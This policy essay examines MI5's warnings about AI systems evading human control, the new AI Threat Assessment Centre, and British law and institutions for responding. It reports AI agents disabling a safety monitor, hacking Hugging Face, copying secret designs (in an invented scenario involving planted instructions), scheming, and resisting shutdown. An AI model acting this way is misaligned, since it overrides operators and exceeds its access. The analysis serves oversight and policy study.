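**An AI insider may have no recruiter.** Martin and Mercer think the most dangerous human insiders are those whom a capable outside group recruits and directs. A counter-intelligence service also has the best chance of catching these insiders, because a recruiter has to contact them, send instructions and usually pay them, and each step can leave a trace. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses "agentic insider threat" for an AI agent that acts against human intent because of a fault in its training, with no outside adversary. If MI5 traced such an agent's behaviour to its origin, it could find only an unintentional mistake by the company that trained it.

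The survey also argues that no test before deployment can detect such an agent, but this follows from its definition of the agent as one that behaves correctly in tests. A real system with the same fault might well fail a test. Still, the argument is a good reason to keep monitoring agents after they pass.

Sometimes an outside recruiter is involved. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) checked a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, against NPSA's guidance on human insiders. The case concerned an AI system that might be scheming against a company called RobotCorp. It did not cover the possibility that the system could influence staff or open the company's files to a hostile outsider. MI5's experience would be most useful in mixed cases like these, though they partly involve human misuse of AI.

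**An AI system has no loyalties.** Investigators can ask whether a human suspect's loyalties are divided, and may be able to appeal to the stronger one. Martin and Mercer list four things that make a person trustworthy: benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. They think the last three apply reasonably well to AI, but are less sure about intentions, because a system's training and instructions shape what it does.

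An AI agent can do damage without malice, like the one that disables a safety monitor to keep its cranes moving. This counts against an objection a sceptic could raise, that a system with no motives cannot be an insider threat in any interesting sense. The RobotCorp study partly supports the objection, noting that the risks from scheming may never arise if an AI agent has no motivation.

**There can be many copies.** A foreign service that recruits one clerk gains one spy, but a company can run thousands of copies of the same AI model, and a fault from training will be in all of them. The copies don't need the secret meetings that a spy ring does. But testers can also put the same model through the same temptation a thousand times, which no employer can do with a job applicant. Martin and Mercer thought that with enough resources it might be possible to evaluate a model in a day. Repeated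 testing is less useful if the model can tell when it is being tested.

**Investigators can't infer an AI system's motives from a life history.** Someone vetting an applicant can ask about debts, grievances and foreign contacts. An AI system has no such past, and its training data is too large for anyone to read through. Investigators could ask the system to explain its behaviour, but Martin and Mercer warn against taking a model's written reasoning as a literal account of how it reached a decision. They add that people's explanations of their own behaviour are not very reliable either.

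MI5 would not bring a proven method to the problem. According to Martin and Mercer, many personnel security practices are backed by only limited evidence, and specialists still struggle to identify reliable early signs that a person will become a threat. Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, which goes too far given the differences between the two.

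The insider comparison is still the best explanation of what MI5 in particular could contribute, but it explains less well why McCallum spoke. Martin and Mercer complained in 2025 that personnel security specialists were mostly not thinking about AI, and nothing McCallum said in October 2025 shows that MI5 had come to the problem by comparing AI to insiders. His language moved closer to that comparison in October 2026, when, as Constantin reported, he spoke of AI as an "actor", a word security officials normally use for people, groups and states.

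Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, said on 5 December 2026 that AI could advance beyond people's ability to control it, according to *MI6 Chief Warns Humanity Could Lose Control of Artificial Intelligence* (The Intellectualist, 2026), a newsletter article that drew on a Sky News report. Her warning is similar to MI5's earlier one, so MI5's job of catching spies at home cannot be the whole reason it raised the risk.

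### The organisations MI5 advises

MI5 also has a practical connection to the problem through NPSA. NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning* describes it as the national technical authority for physical and people security, with decades of research on insiders. Its guidance has also appeared outside the UK, where WaterISAC's *UK National Protective Security Authority* (2026) summarised its five insider-risk principles on an American website for the water industry.

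In his speech, McCallum offered NPSA's help to anyone "operating critical infrastructure or investing in cutting-edge tech". Those organisations are likely to be among the first to use powerful AI agents, and some of them build the models. A water company that lets an agent schedule its pumps and order repairs gives the agent the kind of access a trusted engineer would normally have. NPSA already advises such companies on the risk from trusted staff, so it would make sense for it to advise them on agents too.

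Pistillo and colleagues report that by June 2026, AI models were running on classified US military networks and more than 1.3 million people had used the military's AI platform. Most official US rules on insiders were written for "a person" or "personnel", so they might not apply to the models. NPSA's old and new definitions also refer to a person.

MI5 has the same problem as the organisations it advises, since it uses AI in its own investigations. The tools McCallum described search images and messages on officers' behalf, and he did not say that any of them could act alone. But MI5 holds secrets about its own agents, so it has an obvious interest in knowing what an AI system might do with access to that information.

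None of this is in McCallum's AI passage. He talked about NPSA earlier in the speech, in connection with sabotage, theft, drones and suspicious job adverts. If concern about AI agents inside companies had prompted the warning, he would probably have given companies advice about them, but he gave none.

### The fear of missing something

McCallum's words best support a simpler explanation, that MI5 did not want to be caught unprepared. He called it reckless to ignore AI's potential for harm, and near the end of the speech he said MI5 manages "to lift our gaze to anticipate the next generation of threats and risks".

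He had recently dealt with a danger that MI5 had given less attention for a while. *MI5 forced to ‘pare back’ counter-terrorism work due to rogue states* (2024) quotes him describing, in a recorded interview, a "20- to 30-year holiday" from serious conflict between sophisticated states. "It's back, I'm afraid," he added. With finite resources, MI5 had made "uncomfortable choices" about how to reduce its counter-terrorism work. Someone with that experience might reasonably want to start early on the next problem.

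Intelligence services also have to answer for what they fail to prevent. The public inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, which killed 22 people, examined whether MI5 and the police could have stopped it. MI5's website lists a statement McCallum made after the third volume of the inquiry's report. The inquiry shows the scrutiny that can follow a disaster, though the parallel with AI is imperfect because the inquiry concerned one attacker and a kind of threat MI5 had known for years.

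MI5 has more to lose by staying silent about autonomous AI than by warning about it, because few people will remember a warning if nothing happens, but there will be an inquiry if a disaster follows its silence. It would therefore make sense for McCallum to mention the danger, especially in a heavily hedged sentence, whether he thought the chance of serious harm in the next decade was 2% or 40%. His warning is therefore weak evidence of how likely he thought the harm was.

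Studying autonomous AI takes up officers who could otherwise work on a terrorist plot or a Russian sabotage case, which merely mentioning the risk does not. McCallum said the work had begun but not how many people were doing it. If he had, his claim would be better evidence of real concern than the warning.

### Working with GCHQ and AISI

McCallum presented autonomous AI as a problem for GCHQ and AISI as well as MI5. Cooperation on AI risks was already at least two years old. In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak announced that the government was publishing its analysis of AI risks, including an assessment by British intelligence. He called this "highly unusual".

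Each organisation would see a different part of an incident. If an AI agent started moving between the servers of several British companies, AISI's researchers might recognise the behaviour from their tests, and the NCSC, part of GCHQ, might notice the intrusion. Somebody would then have to work out whether Russia or China was behind it, and that could fall to MI5, which investigates hostile states in the UK.

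The need to identify who or what is behind an intrusion may be the most practical reason for a counter-intelligence service to study autonomous AI. If its officers assume that a person is behind every intrusion, they could spend months looking for a foreign spy who does not exist, or ministers could blame a government that had done nothing. Officers could also make the opposite mistake and accept that an AI system had acted alone when a hostile state had released it. McCallum did not give this reason, but it follows from MI5's existing work.

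Officials elsewhere in government may also have taken the naming of the three organisations together as a sign that the security services took AISI's subject seriously. That is harder to judge without knowing what the three had discussed beforehand.

### What MI5 stood to gain

Government agencies compete for money and attention, and a new danger can bring both. A passage about advanced AI might also attract the mathematicians and programmers MI5 wants to hire. McCallum said in 2021 that recruitment was one purpose of these speeches.

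He may also have wanted a story about MI5 preparing for the future to draw attention away from the failed China case, which had put the service in an awkward position that week.

The AI passage would have been a poor distraction, though. It was short and came near the end of the speech, and the BBC did not mention it among the late changes to his text. Straight after it, he himself brought up another embarrassment, MI5's trouble in the courts. Someone trying to leave the audience with a flattering story would have put the court trouble before the AI passage.

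The budget explanation has a similar weakness, because McCallum did not ask for money, staff or legal powers. In 2021 he had openly argued for a new espionage law, so he was willing to make requests in a threat update. Still, an agency might mention a danger one year and ask for money to deal with it the next. MI5 did get a new centre for AI threats a year later, but that would have been a sensible response to the OpenAI incident anyway, so it does not show what McCallum wanted in 2025.

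Self-interest probably made the subject more attractive to MI5, but it does not explain why McCallum spoke so cautiously. A more frightening speech would have done more for MI5's budget and publicity.

### How far to trust MI5

Some critics think the public should be suspicious of these speeches by default. After McCallum's 2024 threat update, *Spook season with McCallum* (2024), an editorial in the left-wing daily Morning Star, mocked him for making claims about Russia and Iran with evidence that was "too sensitive to share", and accused the security services of a history of publicising bogus evidence for political reasons. The newspaper is openly partisan, but claims that only MI5 can check are hard to rely on whatever one's politics.

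McCallum's 2025 speech gave a stronger reason for caution. In the text that MI5 released, he said the courts had "justly criticised" the service. He was referring to a legal battle with the BBC, which reported that MI5 had given false evidence to three courts. The BBC was covering its own dispute, but McCallum accepted that the criticism was deserved.

He acknowledged that secrecy puts an extra duty on MI5 to meet the highest standards in what it tells a court. A court can test evidence in ways an invited audience cannot, because judges can ask for documents and the other side can challenge a witness. If MI5 gave false evidence under those conditions, the fact that its head made a claim in a speech is not enough reason to accept it.

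Wrong evidence in one legal battle has almost no bearing on whether AI systems can escape human control, so it does not show that the AI warning was false. McCallum did not base the warning on secret intelligence, and its merit does not depend on who gave it. Anyone can compare it with published experiments and, since July 2026, with what OpenAI and its critics have disclosed.

The court criticism matters more for McCallum's claims about MI5's own conduct. He said his teams use AI "ethically and responsibly" and were "on the case" with autonomous systems. MI5 has every reason to present its conduct well, and in October 2025 the public had no way to check either claim.

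## What could MI5 do about an AI system that no person directs?

MI5 could help find out whether a person or a foreign state was behind such a system, which is close to the work it already does. If nobody was, it could offer much less help, because most of its methods involve putting pressure on people, and the offences it usually investigates all require a person to have committed them.

### MI5's methods without a suspect

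Deterrence and arrest depend most on there being a human adversary. MI5 officers cannot arrest people, so the police do it for them. If an AI system has acted on its own, there may be nobody to arrest. The threat of punishment can still influence the people involved with a system. A developer who could be fined heavily for releasing an unsafe agent would probably test it more carefully, but a regulator would have to impose the fine, not MI5.

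MI5 could still use human sources when no person directs an AI system. The people who trained, sold or installed the system may know why it behaves as it does, and many of them would talk openly. In October 2026, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that they had left over safety concerns. A secret source would help most if a developer was hiding an incident. But many leading developers are American, and spying on companies in an allied country could damage relationships that MI5 depends on.

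Of MI5's powers, interception and equipment interference are the easiest to apply to an AI system that no person directs. Interception means reading or listening to communications in transit, and equipment interference means getting into a phone, computer or server to collect information. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 regulates both. Its definition of communications includes signals "between things", so data passing between two machines counts even if no person reads it.

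An interception warrant must relate to a person, an organisation or a set of premises. An equipment interference warrant can instead relate to equipment in a particular place, or equipment used for a particular activity, so MI5 could apply for one without naming a human suspect. Under section 102 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Secretary of State must consider the warrant proportionate and necessary on grounds such as national security. Except in urgent cases, a senior judge must approve the decision before the Secretary of State issues the warrant.

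These warrants are for gathering information. Section 99 allows interference with equipment "for the purpose of obtaining" communications, data about the equipment or other information, and switching off a dangerous agent is a different purpose. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets a minister authorise MI5 to interfere with property where MI5's functions require it, which might cover disabling a server. There is no public case of MI5 using this power against an AI system. If the server were abroad, ministers might turn instead to the National Cyber Force, a partnership between GCHQ and the armed forces that carries out operations against computers overseas.

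MI5 can disrupt a human plot in many ways short of a trial. Ministers can also impose "prevention and investigation measures" under the National Security Act 2023, which restrict what an individual may do but cannot be applied to software. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is to close its accounts and cut off its rented servers. The developer or hosting company can often do this within minutes, without MI5's help.

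Of MI5's tools, protective advice would change least if no person directed the AI system. A company that gives an AI agent only the access it needs, and keeps a reliable way to shut it down, is safer whether the danger comes from a spy, a thief or a fault in the agent's training. But the company has to follow the advice before anything goes wrong.

### The offences need a person

The National Security Act 2023 contains the main modern offences of spying and sabotage for foreign states. Section 1, on protected information, opens with "A person commits an offence if". Prosecutors have to show that the person obtained or disclosed the information for a purpose they knew, or should have known, was prejudicial to the UK's safety or interests, and that the person's conduct met the "foreign power condition".

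Under section 31 of the *National Security Act 2023*, a person meets the foreign power condition if they act for or on behalf of a foreign power and know, or ought reasonably to know, that they are doing so. They also meet it if they intend to benefit a foreign power, and in that case prosecutors do not have to identify which one. Both routes require a person with the necessary knowledge or intention.

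"Person" in a British statute normally includes a company, but does not include an AI system. If a developer carelessly trained an agent that then stole military secrets, the developer would meet the foreign power condition only if it had acted for a foreign state or meant to help one.

The Computer Misuse Act 1990, Britain's main law against hacking, has no such condition, but it also requires a guilty mind. The basic offence is to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing at the time that the access is unauthorised. A criminal who tells an agent to break into a bank is as guilty as if he had typed the commands himself, but the engineer who built the agent is not guilty if he meant it for a harmless purpose and had no idea it would break into anything.

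Under section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, someone who impairs a computer recklessly rather than intentionally can be guilty, but only if they did something unauthorised and knew that it was. If OpenAI's agents had hacked a British company in July 2026 instead of Hugging Face, prosecutors would have had to find someone with that knowledge. A manager who learned of the break-in and restarted the agents anyway would be much easier to prosecute than one who did not know about it.

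The *National Security Act 2023 Explanatory Notes* describe foreign involvement as an aggravating factor in sentencing, so a hacker working for a foreign state can get a longer sentence for an ordinary computer offence.

### Could AISI order a developer to act?

AISI has no statutory power over developers. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company safety assessments differ. In an emergency, if AISI's scientists thought an agent was dangerous and its developer disagreed, they could warn ministers but could not make the company switch it off.

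The government once promised to give AISI a basis in law and planned to consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Ministers have since relied on negotiation, which leaves companies free to withdraw any access to their models that they give voluntarily. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament on 12 October that the government had been working with AI companies and the US government to "retain access" to models before their release.

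The best argument for leaving AISI as it is comes from the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, which warns that becoming a regulator would threaten AISI's status as a trusted technical body. If AISI were a regulator, companies might well hide problems that they would otherwise show its scientists. But the government could avoid this by giving the legal powers to another body.

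The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October 2026, may do something like that. Narayan said the government was considering how to use the bill to protect essential services from loss of control, for example by having near misses reported. An amendment followed on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment would help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen, and that secondary legislation and consultation would follow.

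Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the amendment as much more sweeping. She says the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refused. A developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if, say, an energy company used its model. Smith opposes rushing this through, partly because Britain depends on foreign models and companies already delay or withhold some releases there. She is a critic of the amendment, and much would depend on the later regulations. Powers to inspect companies and require tests are also different from a power to stop a running agent at short notice.

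Some peers have also called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Ministers can already make temporary regulations in an emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, though Parliament did not write that law with AI in mind. A British shutdown order would also be hard to enforce against a server in another country.

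### An invented example

Suppose a company in Bristol makes radar parts for the Royal Air Force and uses an AI agent to order components. The agent can read engineering files and email suppliers. An engineer finds that it has spent nine days copying radar designs to a rented server abroad, though nobody at the company told it to. A foreign intelligence service may have planted instructions in a document the agent read, or the agent may have copied the designs on its own as a way of doing its job.

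The company acts first, by cancelling the agent's passwords, saving the logs and calling the developer. Its defence contract would probably oblige it to tell the Ministry of Defence, and it would have to tell the data protection regulator if personal information had leaked and put people at risk. It can also report the incident to the NCSC. But companies have no general legal duty to report that an AI agent has acted outside its task, and a company with no defence contract might tell nobody.

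MI5 would probably hear about the theft from the NCSC or the Ministry of Defence. At this stage it has a clear role, because stealing military designs is what a hostile state would do. Its officers can check whether the server, or the account used to pay for it, has appeared in earlier spying cases. They can also ask human sources and foreign partners what they know, and apply for a warrant to get into the server. Counter-terrorism police, who also investigate state threats, can look for anyone in Britain who helped.

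Meanwhile, the NCSC and the developer study the logs, and AISI runs the same model on the same task, using files with no planted instructions. The model copies the designs again. Suppose the investigators began with a 50% chance that a state was responsible, and the only other explanation was a fault in the model. They might expect this result 80% of the time if a fault was the cause, but only 10% of the time if a state was. The chance that a state was responsible then falls to about 11%, which an intelligence analyst would call highly unlikely.

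These numbers are made up, but a real investigation could easily end the same way, with state involvement unlikely but not quite ruled out. MI5 would then have to decide how long to keep officers on the case. It would also need to find out who has the radar designs now, because even if nobody directed the agent, a hostile state's intelligence service could have found the server where the agent put them and taken them.

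The investigators' conclusion about who was responsible changes almost everything else:

| Who was behind it | Who would probably lead | Offences | MI5's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign state | MI5 and counter-terrorism police | Spying for a foreign power | Identify the people involved and look for other victims |
| A criminal with no link to a state | The police or the National Crime Agency | Computer misuse | Help if the police need it |
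| Nobody | Unsettled, but probably the NCSC and AISI, working with the developer | Probably none under either Act | Uncertain |

If nobody directed the system and no state has taken the files, the police probably have no suspect. The company might sue the developer, and the data protection regulator might investigate. MI5 could still argue that national security was at stake, since its function under the *Security Service Act 1989* does not depend on a foreign state being involved. But an intrusive warrant would be harder to justify once the hosting company had agreed to delete the files. The remaining work would be to find and correct the fault in the model, which AISI and the developer are far better at doing.

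### Who should lead?

There is a good case for having an organisation other than MI5 lead the response from the start. The developer knows the model best and can often stop it fastest. The NCSC already manages major cyber incidents, and AISI has more than 100 technical specialists. Secrecy could also do harm, because other companies using the same agent need to hear about the fault quickly. Some companies might also hesitate to report an embarrassing mistake if doing so would bring in MI5.

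The government seems to be thinking along these lines. Narayan said it was working with the NCSC, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport on its plans for responding to serious harm by AI agents. He did not mention MI5. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that a major incident of this kind could unfold faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle. In such an emergency, it would be a mistake to wait for investigators to identify a culprit before stopping the agent.

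At the start of an incident, nobody knows whether a person is directing the AI system. According to the NCSC's *Cyber chief*, Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, so an attacker may well be behind an agent that behaves strangely. The developer also has a reason to blame a foreign hacker instead of its own training, or to say nothing. Like MI5, the NCSC can trace attacks to foreign states, using GCHQ's intelligence, but MI5 has the human sources.

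The NCSC should therefore lead the response, with MI5 involved from the first day to investigate whether a person or a state is responsible. MI5 could step back as that became less likely, and return if new evidence appeared. Constantin reported that MI5's new assessment centre, AITAC, draws on experts from AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, which may make it easier for MI5 to step back and return. But if no state is behind an agent and its developer refuses to switch it off, MI5's involvement would not solve the problem. Somebody in government would need a clear legal power to order a shutdown. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among the gaps in British law.

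## What did MI5 do and say in the year that followed?

MI5 said little in public about autonomous AI until 13 October 2026, when McCallum described AI as a risk in itself and announced the AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC). The centre is the best public evidence that MI5 has acted on its statement "We're on the case". But it is unclear whether AITAC will study loss of control or only misuse, and McCallum is not reported to have said how likely loss of control is.

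### The months after the warning

"We're on the case" could describe anything from one officer writing a discussion paper to a large team with its own budget, and MI5's news page does not show which. Its entries between the speech and April 2026 were about the Kenova report on the handling of an informer inside the IRA, the tribunal case *Beth v the Security Service*, and an exhibition that was up for a museum award.

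This is only weak evidence that nothing was happening. MI5 rarely publishes its research, and a study of how an AI agent might get past British security officers would help anyone who wanted to build such an agent.

Other parts of government were more visible. The Home Office answered a question about McCallum's warning in November 2025, and by August 2026 the NCSC was warning about unsanctioned actions by AI models. When the AI minister listed the bodies helping to plan for serious harm by AI agents, he didn't include MI5. He might have named MI5 if it had been leading that work, but ministers don't always mention the intelligence agencies.

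The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers who can see secret material, can ask McCallum in private how many officers worked on autonomous AI and what they concluded. But it removes sensitive passages from its reports before publication, so readers might learn that officers did this work but not what they concluded.

AITAC's existence suggests that MI5 had been working on this, because several organisations had to agree on what the centre would do and which experts they would contribute, and that usually takes months. The planning may have grown out of the work McCallum mentioned in 2025, or it may have begun after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which would have left about three months to prepare. The public record does not show which of these happened.

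### The October 2026 speech

McCallum also discussed many other dangers. Reuters reported that he called Russia "aggressor number one" and said Iran now wanted to attack harder targets, such as military sites. MI5's state-threat caseload had quadrupled in a decade, according to Constantin, and the service was devoting more resources to state threats than it had during the Cold War.

Much of what he said about AI concerned misuse, for which he had firmer evidence than the year before. In 2025 he said that would-be terrorists were trying to use AI for reconnaissance and weapons research. In 2026 he said "We've caught terrorists" seeking to use it to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. He still did not say that AI had made any of them more dangerous, and some of what a chatbot could tell them, such as the layout of a railway station, may also be available on a map.

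He also said that AI was "supercharging" the contest between cyber attackers and defenders, that it could produce propaganda tailored to individuals, and that drones using AI added "a new twist".

The misuse that worried him most was terrorists using AI to develop bioweapons, perhaps including new pathogens. This had not happened yet. Constantin also cited a more cautious view from Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, who had told the Guardian that AI "amplifies expertise that is already there" and does not remove the need for it. She was more immediately concerned about states and well-resourced groups. A chatbot's instructions do not supply the materials, equipment, practical skill or means of delivery that a biological weapon also requires.

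Lentzos's point makes a lone attacker with a laptop a less likely source of a biological attack, but it doesn't make McCallum's concern unreasonable. If AI helps trained biologists more than beginners, MI5 would need to watch for a small number of skilled people and for hostile states that might help them.

McCallum ranked bioweapons first among the ways people might misuse AI. In the remarks Reuters reported, he did not say they worried him more than loss of control. The summary above Constantin's article says bioweapons "worry him most", without specifying that he was ranking only kinds of misuse.

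### An actor smarter than we are

McCallum also treated AI as a danger in its own right. He said people have had "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are" at any point in history. He added that this new problem deserved serious attention, according to a Chinese summary of Reuters' report, 凤凰网's *英国军情五处将伊朗、俄罗斯和人工智能列为威胁* (2026).

Taken literally, the sentence is about the past. He did not say that such an actor exists, when one might arrive or what it would do. But he would have had little reason to say it if he thought the prospect was remote, and he did not hedge it with words like "may" and "potential", as he had hedged his central sentence in 2025.

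The danger he described had also changed. In 2025 he talked about systems that act on their own and may escape control, and in 2026 he talked about superior intelligence, which is a different thing. A chess program beat the world champion in 1997 and was no danger to anyone, because all it could do was choose moves on a board. To hack Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents needed certain skills, internet access and supervisors who had made mistakes, but they did not need to be smarter than people in general.

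An intelligent system becomes dangerous when it also has a reason to act against people and enough access to do damage. McCallum's reported words in 2026 mention neither condition, so in this respect his warning is vaguer than the one in 2025. It is also closer to the argument about superintelligence that peers had been attributing to him since January, before he had said anything like it.

His claim about history is mostly right. People have often faced opponents who outwitted them, and a large organisation can usually out-think one person, but all those opponents were human or made up of humans. This matters to MI5 because investigators try to predict what a suspect will do by putting themselves in the suspect's place. They might, for example, leave a false document where only one employee can find it and wait to see whether it reaches a foreign embassy. An opponent much better at reasoning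 might recognise the trap and leave the document alone, and the investigators would wrongly conclude that the opponent was trustworthy.

Khanna reported that McCallum also said he had received thousands of threat reports in 30 years at MI5 and had learned to judge them soberly. "I'm not easy to alarm, and neither is my organisation," he said. In 2025 he had called himself a tech optimist to try to show that he was not scaremongering. The new statement has the same purpose but sounds more worried, because people usually say they are hard to alarm when something has alarmed them.

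His 30 years of judging human beings are a good reason to trust him about terrorists but a weaker one to trust him about AI, because by his own account nobody has any experience of an actor smarter than people.

### What is AITAC?

AITAC is part of MI5 and draws on experts from AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime. Khanna reported that AITAC will produce "all-source assessments", meaning judgements based on all available information, from secret intelligence to published research. McCallum said it would "separate the bluster from the realities".

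Constantin described it as MI5's third centre of this kind, after the ones for terrorism and state threats. The terrorism centre, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), opened in 2003. Its analysts come from the police, the intelligence agencies and several government departments, and they combine what each organisation knows into one assessment that all of them can use. JTAC also sets the national terrorism threat level, independently of ministers. It raised the level to "severe" in April 2026.

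Suppose newspapers report that a new AI model is copying itself across the internet. Suppose also that AISI has seen the model copy itself in a laboratory test, the NCSC has found no sign of it on British networks, and the National Crime Agency knows of a gang selling ordinary malicious software under the model's name. If each body briefed a different minister, one minister might want to shut down data centres while another did nothing. Analysts working together could compare the three accounts and conclude that the newspapers had confused a real test result with a common fraud.

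When asked how AITAC would work, McCallum said it would give the government "a single version of the truth". Without it, departments might offer competing views. A single assessment would be particularly useful in an emergency, when ministers have little time to decide whom to believe.

It could also hide disagreement that ministers ought to know about. Experts are divided over how likely loss of control is, and if AITAC's analysts settled on a middle position, a minister might read a confident paragraph without learning that half of them had favoured the opposite conclusion.

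JTAC's history shows that an agreed assessment can be wrong. It lowered the threat level in May 2005, about six weeks before suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. Its analysts knew of no group that then had both the intention and the ability to attack the country. This was one mistake among many judgements, and separate departments might have done no better. But AITAC would be wise to record dissent and state how confident it is, as British intelligence analysts are already supposed to do.

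McCallum described AITAC's job as assessing dangers. None of his quoted remarks suggest that it could order a developer to switch off an AI system, so it does not fill the gap in the law that MPs identified in November.

### Does AITAC cover loss of control?

The public descriptions of AITAC do not make clear whether it covers the risk of AI systems evading human control, but there are reasons to think it does. McCallum announced it in a speech in which he called AI a risk in itself, and it draws on AISI, which has teams working on the control of AI systems. AITAC would make less use of that expertise if it dealt only with crime and terrorism.

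But most of the specific dangers he mentioned involve people, and the National Crime Agency is mainly interested in criminals. The intelligence agencies' work with AISI, as Khanna describes it, is also meant to keep an advantage over people who want to misuse AI. The word "threat" in the centre's name fits a focus on misuse too, though McCallum may simply have followed the names of MI5's existing centres.

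AITAC will probably have to consider loss of control whatever its formal remit, because it will often have to assess incidents before anyone knows whether a person was behind them. This is a guess, and MI5 could settle the question by publishing a one-page description of the centre's remit.

A centre inside MI5 could learn of AI incidents that AISI cannot easily detect, because AISI relies on companies to let it test their models. If a laboratory in a hostile country lost control of an AI system and hid the fact, AISI might never hear of it, but a human source or an intercepted message could reveal it. AITAC's analysts could then compare the incident with AISI's tests and tell ministers whether British systems had the same weakness.

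AITAC cannot simply copy JTAC's methods, though, because an AI system that does harm by accident has no hostile intent for analysts to assess. Analysts would have to look at what models can do in tests, how much access companies give the models, and how often the models have already broken their limits. Companies hold much of that information, and British law does not generally require them to hand it over.

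AITAC could still express its conclusions in the usual form. An invented example would be: "There is a realistic possibility that by the end of 2027 an AI agent in the UK will keep running for more than a day after its operator tries to stop it. Confidence: low." On the standard yardstick, "realistic possibility" means a little under 50%. The judgement might be badly wrong, but people would know what it meant and could compare it with what had happened by 2028. McCallum's reported remarks of 2026 contain no such judgement.

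### How the two warnings compare

The table compares the remarks about AI as a danger in itself and leaves out misuse. The 2026 column is based on press reports of the speech.

| | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | Autonomous systems that may evade human oversight and control | An "actor" that is smarter than people and can out-think them |
| Time frame | "Future", "in the years ahead" | None in the reported remarks |
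| Hedges | "Potential", "may", "might", and a disclaimer about Hollywood | None of these in the quoted sentences |
| Institutions | MI5, GCHQ and AISI | MI5, AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency |
| Action | "Scope out" the problem | A new assessment centre |
| Likelihood and severity | Not stated | Not stated in the reported remarks |

The creation of AITAC is the clearest change. Organisations do not normally set up a standing centre until they have decided that a problem needs more than scoping. But AITAC's creation is a response to AI threats in general. If it spends nearly all its time on bioweapons and cyber attacks, the government will have done much more about misuse than about the danger McCallum raised in 2025, that autonomous AI systems may evade human control.

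The institutions involved changed less than the table suggests. All three organisations that McCallum named in 2025 have a part in AITAC, with GCHQ involved through the NCSC. The National Crime Agency is the addition.

His language became firmer, but the reported quotations are a small part of the speech, and journalists tend to choose the most striking sentences. He may have hedged elsewhere in the 2026 speech, so the absence of "may" from the quotations is weaker evidence that he changed his mind than AITAC is.

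The reasons for concern had also become stronger between the two speeches, mainly because of the OpenAI incident, so a firmer warning was justified. The public would have learned more from even a rough probability than it did from a firmer tone.

### Reactions to the speech and the centre

AI was more prominent in the coverage than a year earlier. CNN mentioned AI only in the last two paragraphs of its 2025 report but put it in the headline in 2026, as Egypt Independent's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) shows. But the 2026 report's opening sentence was about AI strengthening states and terrorists, so CNN again presented AI mainly as something people use.

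The Associated Press report, carried in Scripps News' *MI5 chief says Iran is targeting military sites* (2026), led with the Iranian threat to military bases after a suspected plot at RAF Fairford, an American-run air base in England. This was reasonable, because police were investigating an actual case, while McCallum's remark about smarter actors did not describe an actual event.

Adler (2026), who had worked alongside MI5 on and off for 20 years, was much less impressed by the speech. In *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, he compared it to the script of a spy film and argued that one of MI5's main aims is to survive in a "cutthroat public spending environment".

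The film comparison is a little unfair to the remarks Adler quoted, since MI5 said it had already caught terrorists trying to use AI in this way. His point about money is better, and stronger now than it would have been in 2025, when McCallum announced nothing new for AI. MI5 gains staff from other bodies and influence over what ministers believe by housing the centre. But without a published budget, it is hard to say whether AITAC is an expensive expansion or a few dozen people sharing an office.

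In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026), the extremism expert Farah Pandith supported the attention to AI and thought AITAC made sense. Her example was a propaganda newsreader in a helmet and combat fatigues, which Islamic State supporters created with AI after a 2024 attack on a Russian concert venue. She was praising AITAC as a response to misuse, so her support doesn't bear on whether MI5 should study loss of control.

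Pandith thought McCallum had neglected other dangers. She said he mentioned "polarizing algorithms" only in passing, though they help draw young people into extremism, and MI5 was investigating a thirteen-year-old. She also noted that he never used the word "hate", although hate crimes in England and Wales had risen by 7% in the year to March 2026.

Her complaint about algorithms has something in common with McCallum's 2025 warning. A video site might set its algorithm to keep people watching, and the algorithm might learn that a lonely teenager watches longest when the videos get more extreme. Nobody at the company wants to produce a terrorist, and the algorithm has no intent to harm. This isn't loss of control, because the company can change the algorithm at any time. But it is a familiar case of an automated system doing harm while pursuing a badly chosen goal, and McCallum could have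 used it to explain why intent is not the only thing that matters.

People who want MI5 to concentrate on hostile states can also cite incident figures. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting essential services and the organisations that support them in the year to May 2026, and believed about three quarters were linked to states. There is no comparable list of British incidents caused by AI systems acting alone.

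These figures justify spending far more on Russia, Iran and China than on autonomous AI, but they are no reason to spend nothing on it, because past incidents are a poor guide to a danger that grows as the technology improves. A small centre that warned ministers early would cost little compared with MI5's work on state threats, provided it didn't take the few specialists the NCSC needs for attacks already under way.

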